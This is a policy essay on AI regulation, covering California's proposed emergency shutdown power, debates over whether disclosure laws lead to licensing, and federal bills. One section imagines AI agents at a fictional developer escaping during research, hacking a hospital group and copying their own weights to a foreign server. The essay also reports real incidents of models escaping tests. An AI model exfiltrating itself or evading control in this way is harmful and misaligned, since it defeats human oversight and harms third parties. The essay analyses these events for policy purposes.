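New York is less far along. Governor Hochul said in September that the state might require a kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, she promised to make AI regulation a major subject of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). She has launched a state centre at Binghamton University to test AI models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies make public, so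 it would be little help in deciding whether to stop an unreleased model.

Under a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, the federal testing centre, CAISI, would license verification organizations to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate and recommend changes. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that an aide promised the introduced version would force companies to do whatever their verifier considered necessary. That would be a conditional duty triggered by the verifier's finding. CAISI would probably have to confirm each finding, because the Constitution limits the powers of private bodies.

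The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years. That ban would almost certainly cover California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, and it might also cover an order to halt a training run.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a gentler trigger for the same danger. The government would define in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that threshold, incentives would push it to move resources from the riskiest research towards safety or towards spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would do less damage than a shutdown if the threshold turned out to be wrong, but it might be too weak for a company that expected automated research to put it permanently ahead.

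The November elections improved the prospects for federal action. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks there may be supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting and kill switches. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so even if they all voted to override, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

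### A shutdown order at Alder

Suppose California enacts the shutdown proposal as it stands, and in 2028 AI agents at Alder, the imaginary developer, escape while doing internal research. They break into a hospital group's computers and copy the model's weights to a rented server abroad.

The hospital group may well notice first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Alder's 48 hours start when Alder discovers the incident. If Alder takes five days to recognise the intruders as its own agents, the state might not hear from Alder until a week after the break-in. A verification organization working inside Alder might cut that to a day, if it can see the agents' activity through records the agents can't alter.

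Officials then have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Nobody has died, so they would struggle to show that a catastrophe is imminent. They could more easily show a risk of losing human control, because a copy of the model is already outside Alder's control. But Alder says it has stopped the agents and is cooperating, and the state is supposed to intervene only if a company fails or refuses to act. The decision depends on whether Alder is right about its own systems, and only the verifier could quickly tell officials whether it is. The law should therefore probably make Alder prove that containment has worked.

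Next, they need to choose what to switch off. They could order Alder to stop the research run, disable every agent and cut the model's internet access while leaving its ordinary chatbot online. Whether the computers are in Texas matters fairly little, because California can give orders to a company based in California about machines the company controls elsewhere. A cloud provider with no business in California would have a better argument for ignoring the state's orders.

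The copied weights are much harder to deal with, because the copy needs only a few chips and Alder can't turn those chips off. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan. California would have to ask the server's owner, federal authorities or a foreign government for help. Shutting down Alder's chatbot would not affect the copy, so the rule requiring the least restrictive measure might even forbid the shutdown. The power is therefore most useful before the weights escape, when officials have the least evidence that anything is wrong.

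Alder could challenge the order in a California court by arguing that the evidence fell short of the law's standard, or in a federal court by arguing that the order violated the US Constitution. The model would stay off until a judge intervened. The judge might have a day or two to assess confidential logs and expert testimony, so the state should probably identify suitable judges and technical advisers before the first case.

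If the order stands, officials must withdraw it once the imminent danger has passed. They can tell when Alder's agents are under control, but may never be able to confirm that the stolen copy is. A law could let Alder restart its own systems while still requiring it to help find the stolen weights.

### Due process, speech and borders

OpenAI now says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. For models on a company's own computers, this largely answers companies' earlier objection that such a switch couldn't be built. Jackson (2025) recounts in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face were among the critics of SB 1047, which some attacked for "technically infeasible requirements".

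The due process objection is that officials could shut down a product before its owner gets a hearing. Anthropic argued in June that if recalling a model over one narrow flaw became the general standard, no company could release new models. But American courts have long let officials destroy spoiled food first and hear the owner afterwards. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. California's proposal comes much closer to this than Lutnick's letter did, because it requires evidence, a limited order and a way to appeal. An 18-day shutdown could still be very expensive for a company, and a legislature could reasonably compensate companies for orders that a court later found unjustified.

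Free speech could be a greater obstacle for rules about model outputs. In November 2026, Governor Hochul vetoed a New York bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers, though the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), she was concerned that the bill covered artistic and expressive content and might raise constitutional problems. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it on similar grounds.

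A shutdown would restrict far more speech than a warning label, since millions of people use these models to write and to find information. California could more easily defend an order to stop agents from breaking into computers, which is conduct, than one that silenced a chatbot because of its answers. An order against a model that explains how to make a biological weapon would fall between the two. Any of these orders would be easier to defend if it covered only the dangerous function.

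Companies could also argue that one state should not control a product sold across the country. The initiative's drafters tried to avoid this problem in their text, published by the Attorney General of California, by excluding activity wholly outside the state that has no material connection to its users, facilities or staff. The Supreme Court has given states some room to regulate products sold nationally. In 2023, it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from farms in other places.

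The economic objection is harder to answer. The initiative would cover a company that had its main frontier research site or at least 100 frontier AI workers in California, so a company could avoid coverage by moving enough people out of the state. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected that some companies might change their research or investment plans in response. If they left, California would lose tax revenue and some of its influence over the laboratories it most wanted to supervise.

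The most serious objection is the risk of abuse, which June's export order illustrates. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with the company, and it had sued the government, alleging illegal retaliation. No proof connects the export order to that dispute, but the suspicion can't be dismissed because the reasons for the order weren't published. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports a federal power to block models in extraordinary situations, but wants it protected from "impulse and political favoritism".

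Declining to create an emergency power over AI would not have protected Anthropic, because the administration used an old law. A statute with written conditions at least gives a judge a standard for reviewing an official's decision. It would do more good if it also made its procedure the government's only way to shut down a model, since an official who dislikes the conditions could otherwise go back to export controls. California can restrict its own officials this way, but only Congress can change the powers that Lutnick used.

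California's proposal should also separate the people who order a shutdown from those who review it. The Office of Emergency Services helped develop the proposal, receives companies' incident reports and would investigate after each order. If the office also helped issue the order, it would have an interest in finding that the emergency was real.

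## Do transparency laws lead to licensing?

SB 53 was less than 14 months old when California's experts recommended minimum safety standards, compulsory testing and an emergency shutdown power. Opponents of the bill had feared something like this. In the week the legislature was due to vote on it, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2025), wrote in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies saw the bill as the first step down a slippery slope. The last step would be *licensing*, a requirement that developers get government permission before training or releasing a model.

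The fear that transparency laws lead to licensing matters most to people with long timelines. They can accept a disclosure law because it imposes only a light burden, but accepting it would be a mistake if such laws reliably turned into heavy regulation.

### The objection

Critics have mostly made separate parts of this argument. City Journal (2025) warned that New York's RAISE Act could turn "a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", in which people may experiment freely unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes the states' broad compliance duties as a rejection of that idea. Albergotti heard that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason for a federal block on state AI laws.

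The California Chamber of Commerce came closest to describing how transparency laws could lead to licensing. In 2026 it objected to an early version of SB 813, a bill on independent checks of AI. That version would have had a state commission write safety standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the Chamber could not tell whether these standards would be advice, unofficial benchmarks or "prerequisites for compliance" with other laws.

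Together, these complaints make a serious argument that disclosure laws make licensing easier to pass. A disclosure law gives some office a reason to exist, and in New York and Illinois it also gives the state a register of developers. It puts terms such as "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" into law. Without it, supporters of licensing would have to create all of this and defend it in one bill. With it in place, an amendment of a few words could get most of the way to licensing by requiring developers to have a safety report approved before release, rather than just published. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each legislator may want only the next step.

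Some supporters do hope that transparency laws will lead to stricter regulation. The forum post *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* doubts that either law will do much alone, and calls starting small and working up "a classic political strategy". In June 2025, before SB 53 passed, Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* predicted that California would begin with transparency and reporting, then add third-party evaluation, and finally adopt comprehensive regulation. The state has since completed the first two stages in that order.

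### How one law can make the next likelier

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), treats a slippery slope as any process by which one decision makes a later one more likely. Volokh stresses that there are many such processes, and distinguishing them is useful because each leads to different predictions.

His model case is the claim that gun registration leads to confiscation. Once the police have a list of owners, confiscation becomes cheaper, so some people who opposed it because of its cost may now support it. The same could happen with AI licensing. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an early version of California's register of AI auditors. Suppose a full licensing system would cost $40 million a year, and a legislator thinks it is worth $35 million.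 She votes no. If the state already spends $10 million a year on a register that the system could use, licensing costs only $30 million more, so she votes yes, though she still values it at $35 million.

This mechanism looks weak for SB 53. A list of gun owners gives a government most of what it needs to confiscate guns, but the few companies that train frontier models are already well known. The hard part of licensing is finding people who can judge whether a model is safe, and SB 53 does little to supply them. The shared vocabulary is a better example of the mechanism. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. But SB 1047 and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that figure before SB 53 did.

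Volokh also describes "enforcement need" slopes, in which a mild rule works badly, so people demand a stricter one to make it work. The evidence for this kind of slope is much better. In November 2025, ARI complained that SB 53 had no emergency response mechanism, no standards for judging companies' promises, and no requirement that companies reduce even serious risks they found in their own products. A year later, the state's experts proposed to fill most of these gaps. Critics of regulation can fairly say that passing a weak law makes people notice what it lacks.

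Laws can also change attitudes. Volokh argues that people often take a law's existence as a sign that its justification is probably sound, and then accept other proposals with the same justification. He quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban and valued a ban on assault weapons mainly for getting the public used to regulation. People who think the justification for SB 53 was the public's right to know what companies know should favour more disclosure, while those who think it was that the models could kill thousands might favour licensing. Polls from similar states with and without such laws would help to test this effect. California's legislature gives some indirect evidence against it. In July 2026, nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, the Assembly committee reported that the state had still not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI, despite numerous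 attempts.

People may also tolerate a series of small changes that they would have rejected as a single large one. California's experts want companies to report critical safety incidents sooner, and hardly anyone would protest a shorter deadline. But everyone affected will notice a power to shut down a company's main product.

A law can also shift political power, as when a change in who may vote alters later elections. In California, AI auditors are the group to watch, because they would profit from compulsory audits and will soon have an official register. If they start paying for lobbyists, that will support the critics' claim that transparency laws lead to licensing. The election results of the laws' sponsors provide little evidence so far, since Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress and Alex Bores lost his primary.

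Finally, a victory can create momentum by persuading undecided politicians that a movement is winning. The critics' best single piece of evidence is probably Illinois, which largely copied SB 53 and added annual audits. Its legislature finished the bill in May 2026, before the public knew of the attack on Hugging Face. In New York, however, the lighter SB 53 served as a reason to do less when Governor Hochul had the RAISE Act cut back to resemble it.

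### Auditors need permission, developers don't

SB 813 and AB 1405, the second stage of California's sequence, apply to the people who check AI systems. The two laws can look like licensing because they control who may do that work.

SB 813 was originally closer to a licensing law. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney's first version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators replaced this scheme with the standards commission that worried the Chamber of Commerce, then dropped the commission too. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, accepted the final one by 37 to 0.

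The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations. The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The organizations may charge those companies market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire such an organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI. McNerney called the framework voluntary in his press release on the signing.

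Lawsuits can still make voluntary certificates necessary in practice, especially if insurers start asking for them. If a model harms someone and the victim sues, the court can treat an audit as relevant evidence, though not as proof that the developer behaved well. A company without an audit might therefore look careless to a jury.

AB 1405 is stricter, but only towards auditors. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register with the agency before selling audits of the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must also pay a fee, disclose information about themselves, and avoid financial ties that would impair their judgement. The agency can remove those who break the rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from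 seeking one during the audit. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that Newsom's September order brings key work on the register forward to December 2027.

Accounting has worked like this for a long time. The state licenses accountants, and many companies have to hire one, but a car maker doesn't need the accountancy board's permission to sell a new car. A simple test is that a developer needs a licence if it has to wait when the government does nothing, but not if it can go ahead until someone stops it.

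Some federal proposals are closer to licensing. The bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent verification of the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The think tank Third Way goes further in *Check Before Launch*, calling for a mandatory process that determines whether a frontier model is safe before the public gets it.

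| Law or proposal | Who needs official approval | What happens to a release if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody | It goes ahead |
| SB 813 | Auditors who want the state's designation | It goes ahead |
| AB 1405, from 2029 | Auditors, who must register | It goes ahead |
| California's November recommendations | Verification organizations | It apparently goes ahead, if the developer has met the minimum standards |
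| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Verification organizations | It goes ahead unless a court blocks it |
| Third Way's proposal | Developers | It waits |

California has therefore not adopted licensing for developers, and its experts have not clearly recommended it. The November package could still become a licensing system without being called one. If the legislature barred the release of any model until a verifier certified that it met the state's standards, developers would need permission from a state-approved private body. Whoever drafts the bill should have to state plainly how a failed test would affect a model's release date.

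### Did the law or the incidents cause the change?

SB 53's transparency rules can't have prompted the two auditor bills, although SB 53 may have helped them pass. Legislators introduced both auditor bills on February 21, 2025, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* and the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025). Wiener did not turn SB 53 into a transparency bill until July.

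It is more plausible that SB 53 and SB 813 have a common origin than that one led to the other. The governor's expert report of June 2025 recommended both transparency and third-party evaluation. McNerney describes SB 813 as carrying out one of the report's main recommendations, and SB 53 carried out another. The legislature finished SB 53 first.

The events of 2024 make it even harder to argue that transparency laws lead to stricter rules. Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included audits and a kill switch, that year, before the state had a frontier transparency law. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called SB 53's success a spectacular comeback for the previous year's biggest AI regulatory defeat. California went from a strict bill to a light law and then back to strict proposals. Wiener said in September that he was glad his 2024 framework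 was still guiding policy, according to CalMatters. Calls for licensing are older still. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The legislature had wanted strict rules all along, so the change to explain is Newsom's. He vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it could hold back innovation. CalMatters attributes his reversal to public alarm after the summer's attacks. In his November announcement, reported in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), he cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. He is also a likely presidential candidate who wants to contrast himself with Trump, so his stated reasons may not be his only ones. But the timing is consistent with them, since he went almost a year under SB 53 without asking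 for a kill switch and then asked for one two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

SB 53 probably affected the form of the new proposals more than their timing. Officials already had a list of reportable incidents to lengthen and safety frameworks to verify. Without SB 53, a governor alarmed by the same attacks would have had to start from scratch or from SB 1047.

### Medicine labels and chemical releases

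American drug regulation is the best historical case for the view that transparency laws lead to licensing. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was largely a labelling law. It prohibited false labels and made sellers disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine, but they could still sell a dangerous medicine if the label was accurate.

Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but it stalled for years. In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the stronger law the next year. Manufacturers then had to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could normally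 start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object.

The last step came in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used the agency's existing powers to keep it off the American market. Congress responded by requiring evidence that a new drug worked as well as evidence that it was safe. It also required the FDA to approve the drug before it could be sold, so a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had not objected. The labelling law had become a licensing system after 56 years.

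Both of Volokh's best-supported mechanisms operated here. The FDA already had inspectors, so the next law would cost less to enforce, and the absurd charge about the word "elixir" showed that the old law was too weak. But these pressures had not been enough to pass a new law in the four years before the poisonings. The disasters changed legislators' votes, much as the 2026 incidents seem to have changed Newsom's position.

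A disclosure rule can also last for decades without leading to licensing. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and a smaller leak in West Virginia followed the next year. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the Toxics Release Inventory. Each year, factories have to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. Four decades later, the inventory covers many more chemicals and industries, but it has never become a licensing system. Regulators even loosened the reporting rules in 2006, though Congress reversed the change in 2009.

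This is only partly reassuring for AI companies. Other laws already required permits for much industrial pollution, so nobody needed to turn the inventory into a permit system. The inventory's early figures also helped build support for tighter federal controls on toxic air pollution in 1990. AI in 2026 looks more like medicine before 1938, when the law covered honest descriptions but there was no general system of permission. If serious incidents continue, I think AI is more likely to follow the path of drug law than that of the chemical inventory, though I see no reason it has to take 56 years.

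### What happens without an early law

Licensing may come sooner without a disclosure law than with one. A Lawfare article defending modest AI safety bills argued that if they failed, the likely result was "worse law or no law at all". After a disaster, legislators would write rules in a hurry with little information, and the public would have little patience for moderate ones.

The events of June 2026 support this. The federal government had no transparency law for frontier models, and almost no other rules for them, when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's exports in a single letter. Third Way's case for mandatory vetting starts from this kind of improvised federal control and relies little on SB 53.

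The drug laws show that early rules don't guarantee moderation later, but they may make the response more competent. In 1937, the FDA had inspectors who could trace the poisonous medicine, and they recovered most of what the company had shipped. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53 on similar grounds, because the law is narrow enough to leave room for experiments and gives the state data about risks as they emerge. This suggests that not all opponents of heavy regulation see disclosure as a trap.

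### Can legislators stop at disclosure?

Volokh points out that fear of a slippery slope can defeat the best policy, because people who support it in principle may vote against it to avoid later steps. A believable limit on those steps could therefore help a disclosure law pass.

Promises not to regulate further are not believable enough. In 1993, when a health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, was dealing with cigarette machines, one of its officials said there was no "slippery slope" toward banning smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in restaurants and taverns, as Volokh recounts in the conclusion to his series. Ordinary legislation is only a little stronger than a promise, because the next legislature can repeal it. SB 813 stated that no developer had to hire a verifier, and 70 days later the state's experts recommended making verification compulsory.

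Constitutional limits are harder to remove. People can accept gun registration more easily if the constitution forbids confiscation, although Volokh notes that even this protection rests on a 5–4 Supreme Court decision. In California, voters could set a limit by ballot initiative, which the legislature generally can't amend without voters' approval unless the initiative allows it. But a limit that strong would be dangerous if powerful AI arrived soon and the state needed to act.

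Expiry dates are more flexible, and they matter most on long timelines, because a law that lasts for decades has more chances to expand. If a disclosure law had a 5 percent chance of turning into licensing each year, the total chance would be about 10 percent after two years and 64 percent after twenty. If each new duty had an expiry date but basic disclosure did not, supporters would have to defend the duty again, and the record of past incidents would remain. The legislature could also fix the law's purpose, for example by limiting it to catastrophic risk, and require officials to publish their evidence before proposing stricter rules.

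None of these safeguards should block an expansion that the evidence supports. The California report recommended disclosure partly so that later laws could be based on better information, and refusing to use that information would defeat this purpose. But not every expansion is wise. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had sharply reduced the number of new medicines without much improving their quality, and economists still disagree about how much delay is worth accepting for safety.

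A fair test is whether a legislature with the same evidence, but no existing law, would take the same step. Compulsory outside testing probably passes this test, since the public learned only through a lawsuit how often OpenAI had reportedly lost control of its agents. The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is harder to justify from the same incidents, because agents that break into other companies' computers are a different problem from AI that designs its own successor. Supporters of the cap need separate evidence, such as METR's finding that AI was speeding up development at Anthropic, and they should have to show why a cap is better than disclosing the computing power involved.

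## Do people with opposed timelines agree on these rules?

Some people who disagree by decades about when powerful AI will arrive have agreed in writing on disclosure. They agree much less about what should come after disclosure.

Kokotajlo, the short-timeline forecaster, and Dean Ball, a critic of heavy regulation, disagreed about SB 1047. Within weeks of Newsom's veto, they published a joint essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). It proposes four measures that governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

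- A developer tells the public when it first sees a major new capability in a model, as defined by its own safety plan. It doesn't have to explain how it got there, and a federal agency could pass on the news without naming the company.
- It publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- It publishes its safety cases, redacted where necessary. No regulator has to approve them.
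- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get roughly the protection that SB 1047 offered.

Kokotajlo and Ball argued that the public can't decide whether to regulate something it knows nothing about. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws, or do nothing when it should act. But their essay is weaker evidence of agreement between people with opposed timelines than between people who disagree about regulation, because both say they are deeply uncertain about where AI is heading and neither gives a date.

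### The authors of two opposed forecasts

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint text from 2025, provides stronger evidence. Three of its authors, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*. Their median dates for "strong AGI", which does virtually everything people can do but faster and more cheaply, were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

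The text grew out of a two-day workshop where some of its authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They say they want legislation that people can support whatever timeline turns out to be right, which is close to the definition of a timeline-robust rule.

| Measure | Kokotajlo and Ball, 2024 | Joint text, 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety documents | Safety cases | Safety measures, and detailed reports on why a system is safe | A safety framework, and a report on each release |
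| News of a new capability | Public, when the company first sees it | Capability trends reach the public quickly | In the release report or a confidential summary |
| Goals and principles given to models | Published | Reach the public quickly | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Not among the four measures | Reach the public quickly | Confidential reports to the state |
| Whistleblowers | Protected roughly as in SB 1047 | Stronger protection | Protection mainly for safety staff |
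| Outside audits | Not among the four measures | Regular, during and after training | Not required |
| Official approval | Rejected for safety cases | Not mentioned | Not required |

The joint text also calls for legal protection for independent safety researchers and more technical expertise in government. It says that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

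These writers wanted more on audits and early notice of new capabilities than California enacted, so their dispute over timelines can't explain why SB 53 is so light. The legislature's concessions to opponents, many of them in the industry, explain it better.

The joint text's authors have since diverged in their forecasts. They all expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did when they wrote, although the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The case for the shared measures still holds, because the authors did not base it on the earlier forecast.

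### Resilience and the conservative case

In their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make their own case for acting under uncertainty. They consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, so they would not assign a value to *p* in the earlier cost example. They recommend reducing the uncertainty and making society more *resilient*, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. Their proposals include transparency duties, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and helping defenders, such as software companies, use AI to find security flaws.

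Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other measures would be dangerous if *AI 2027* is right. For example, they favour competition and open models, partly because concentrating powerful AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that such measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone with short timelines would instead want companies to guard their models' weights against theft. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

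Support for disclosure has also come from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His argument depends on how fast AI progresses, not on when powerful AI arrives, and the same is true of calculating lead time for capability triggers.

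Not all of Bailey's colleagues share his view. Six weeks later, Howell (2026) argued in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, published on the institute's website, that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models.

Companies and policy researchers have reached similar conclusions. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* notes that people disagree about "whether and when" models could pose catastrophic risks, and argues that disclosure could supply the evidence for deciding on further rules. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, including in Michigan and Massachusetts bills. The Carnegie group, which includes Ziosi and which Ball advised, adds that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". People can easily agree on these rules as a starting point even if they expect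 different rules to follow.

### What evidence would justify stricter rules?

The joint text predicts that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028. But Narayanan and Kapoor think a high score is weak evidence that AI can do the underlying job. *AI 2027* also recognizes a gap between benchmarks and real work, but it treats certain tests, including one of research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development. If a law imposed heavy duties once AI reached a certain score on that test, both camps might correctly predict when that would happen and still disagree about whether the score meant anything.

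Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a more promising trigger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks to prevent it from producing superintelligence, but Asterisk quotes their admission that their thesis is more likely to be wrong "if RSI is achieved". The change is hard to notice in time because both camps expected partial automation to speed up AI research somewhat. METR's finding that development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast could be an early sign of an intelligence explosion or the kind of moderate improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Researchers from both camps were working on measurements that would distinguish their two futures earlier, which would be very useful to a legislature.

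They also disagree about whether a forecast can justify a rule at all. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects treating "speculative" risks as a separate, lower-priority category and waiting until a risk is immediate to prepare for it. On short timelines, the evidence dilemma makes this a strong objection. But a government that accepted every plausible forecast as grounds for heavy regulation would have no obvious limit on how much it regulated.

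### Who decides, and what happens next?

Members of Congress have proposed very different ways to go beyond disclosure. The bills below are those covered in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Proposal | When it applies | Who is in charge | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Allows orders to suspend or restrict the model |
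| AI Kill Switch Act | After certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of homeland security | Allows shutdown orders |
| SAFE AI Act | As a standing process | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Tests and verifies models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Immediately | A new federal agency, once it exists | Bars the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development until the agency exists |

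The AI Kill Switch Act suits someone who expects smaller disasters to come before larger ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, makes more sense to someone who fears that the first disaster could be unrecoverable. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Some existing models might already qualify, depending on how the criteria combine. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman condemned the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

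The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the standby powers discussed earlier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an independent verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary has to justify the order. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would limit the improvised use of export controls.

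But the bill would leave the dispute over AI's dangers to the verifiers, who would judge whether a very large developer had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. As an invented example, suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits, and the only danger is a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of that disaster at 1 in 1,000 expects a loss of $1 billion and approves the precautions. One who puts it at 1 in 10 expects a loss of $100 billion and does not. An official licence would not make either verifier's estimate more reliable.

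Others want different bodies to enforce the rules. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, and also protect data and competition. They think rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but are "wholly incomplete". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Critics who distrust the industry would probably prefer the agency to Hassabis's body, which might suit those who distrust government.

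### Too weak or too speculative

People with short timelines often support disclosure but consider it inadequate. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports a fear that companies won't have time to prepare safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work, noted that Anthropic's chief executive predicted AGI by 2026, but that the company had no plan to be secure enough for AGI by then. A published framework would reveal such a gap but wouldn't make the company close it.

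The AI Futures Project now wants much stronger transparency. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* discusses who should see companies' algorithmic secrets, who should know about current experiments, and who should get real-time access to data centres. These measures are part of a plan for a US-China agreement that would not depend on trust. A verifiable treaty needs something like this access, but SB 53 doesn't give it even to California officials.

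At the other extreme, Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known sceptics of rapid AI progress, support disclosure. Another sceptic could coherently reject even disclosure, particularly if they fear it will lead to stricter rules. They could object that SB 53 makes companies spend staff time writing about mass deaths that no AI model has caused, and that official reports about imaginary disasters could make the public more willing to accept unnecessary restrictions.

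The more prominent opposition relies on other arguments. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, argued that state bills like those in California and New York risked imposing costs far outside the state that outweighed the local benefits. Someone who expected AGI next year could make the same constitutional argument.

### The fight over state laws

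The federal fight over who should regulate AI tests how much timelines matter in politics. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill but withdrew the proposal after strong public opposition, as Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* recounts.

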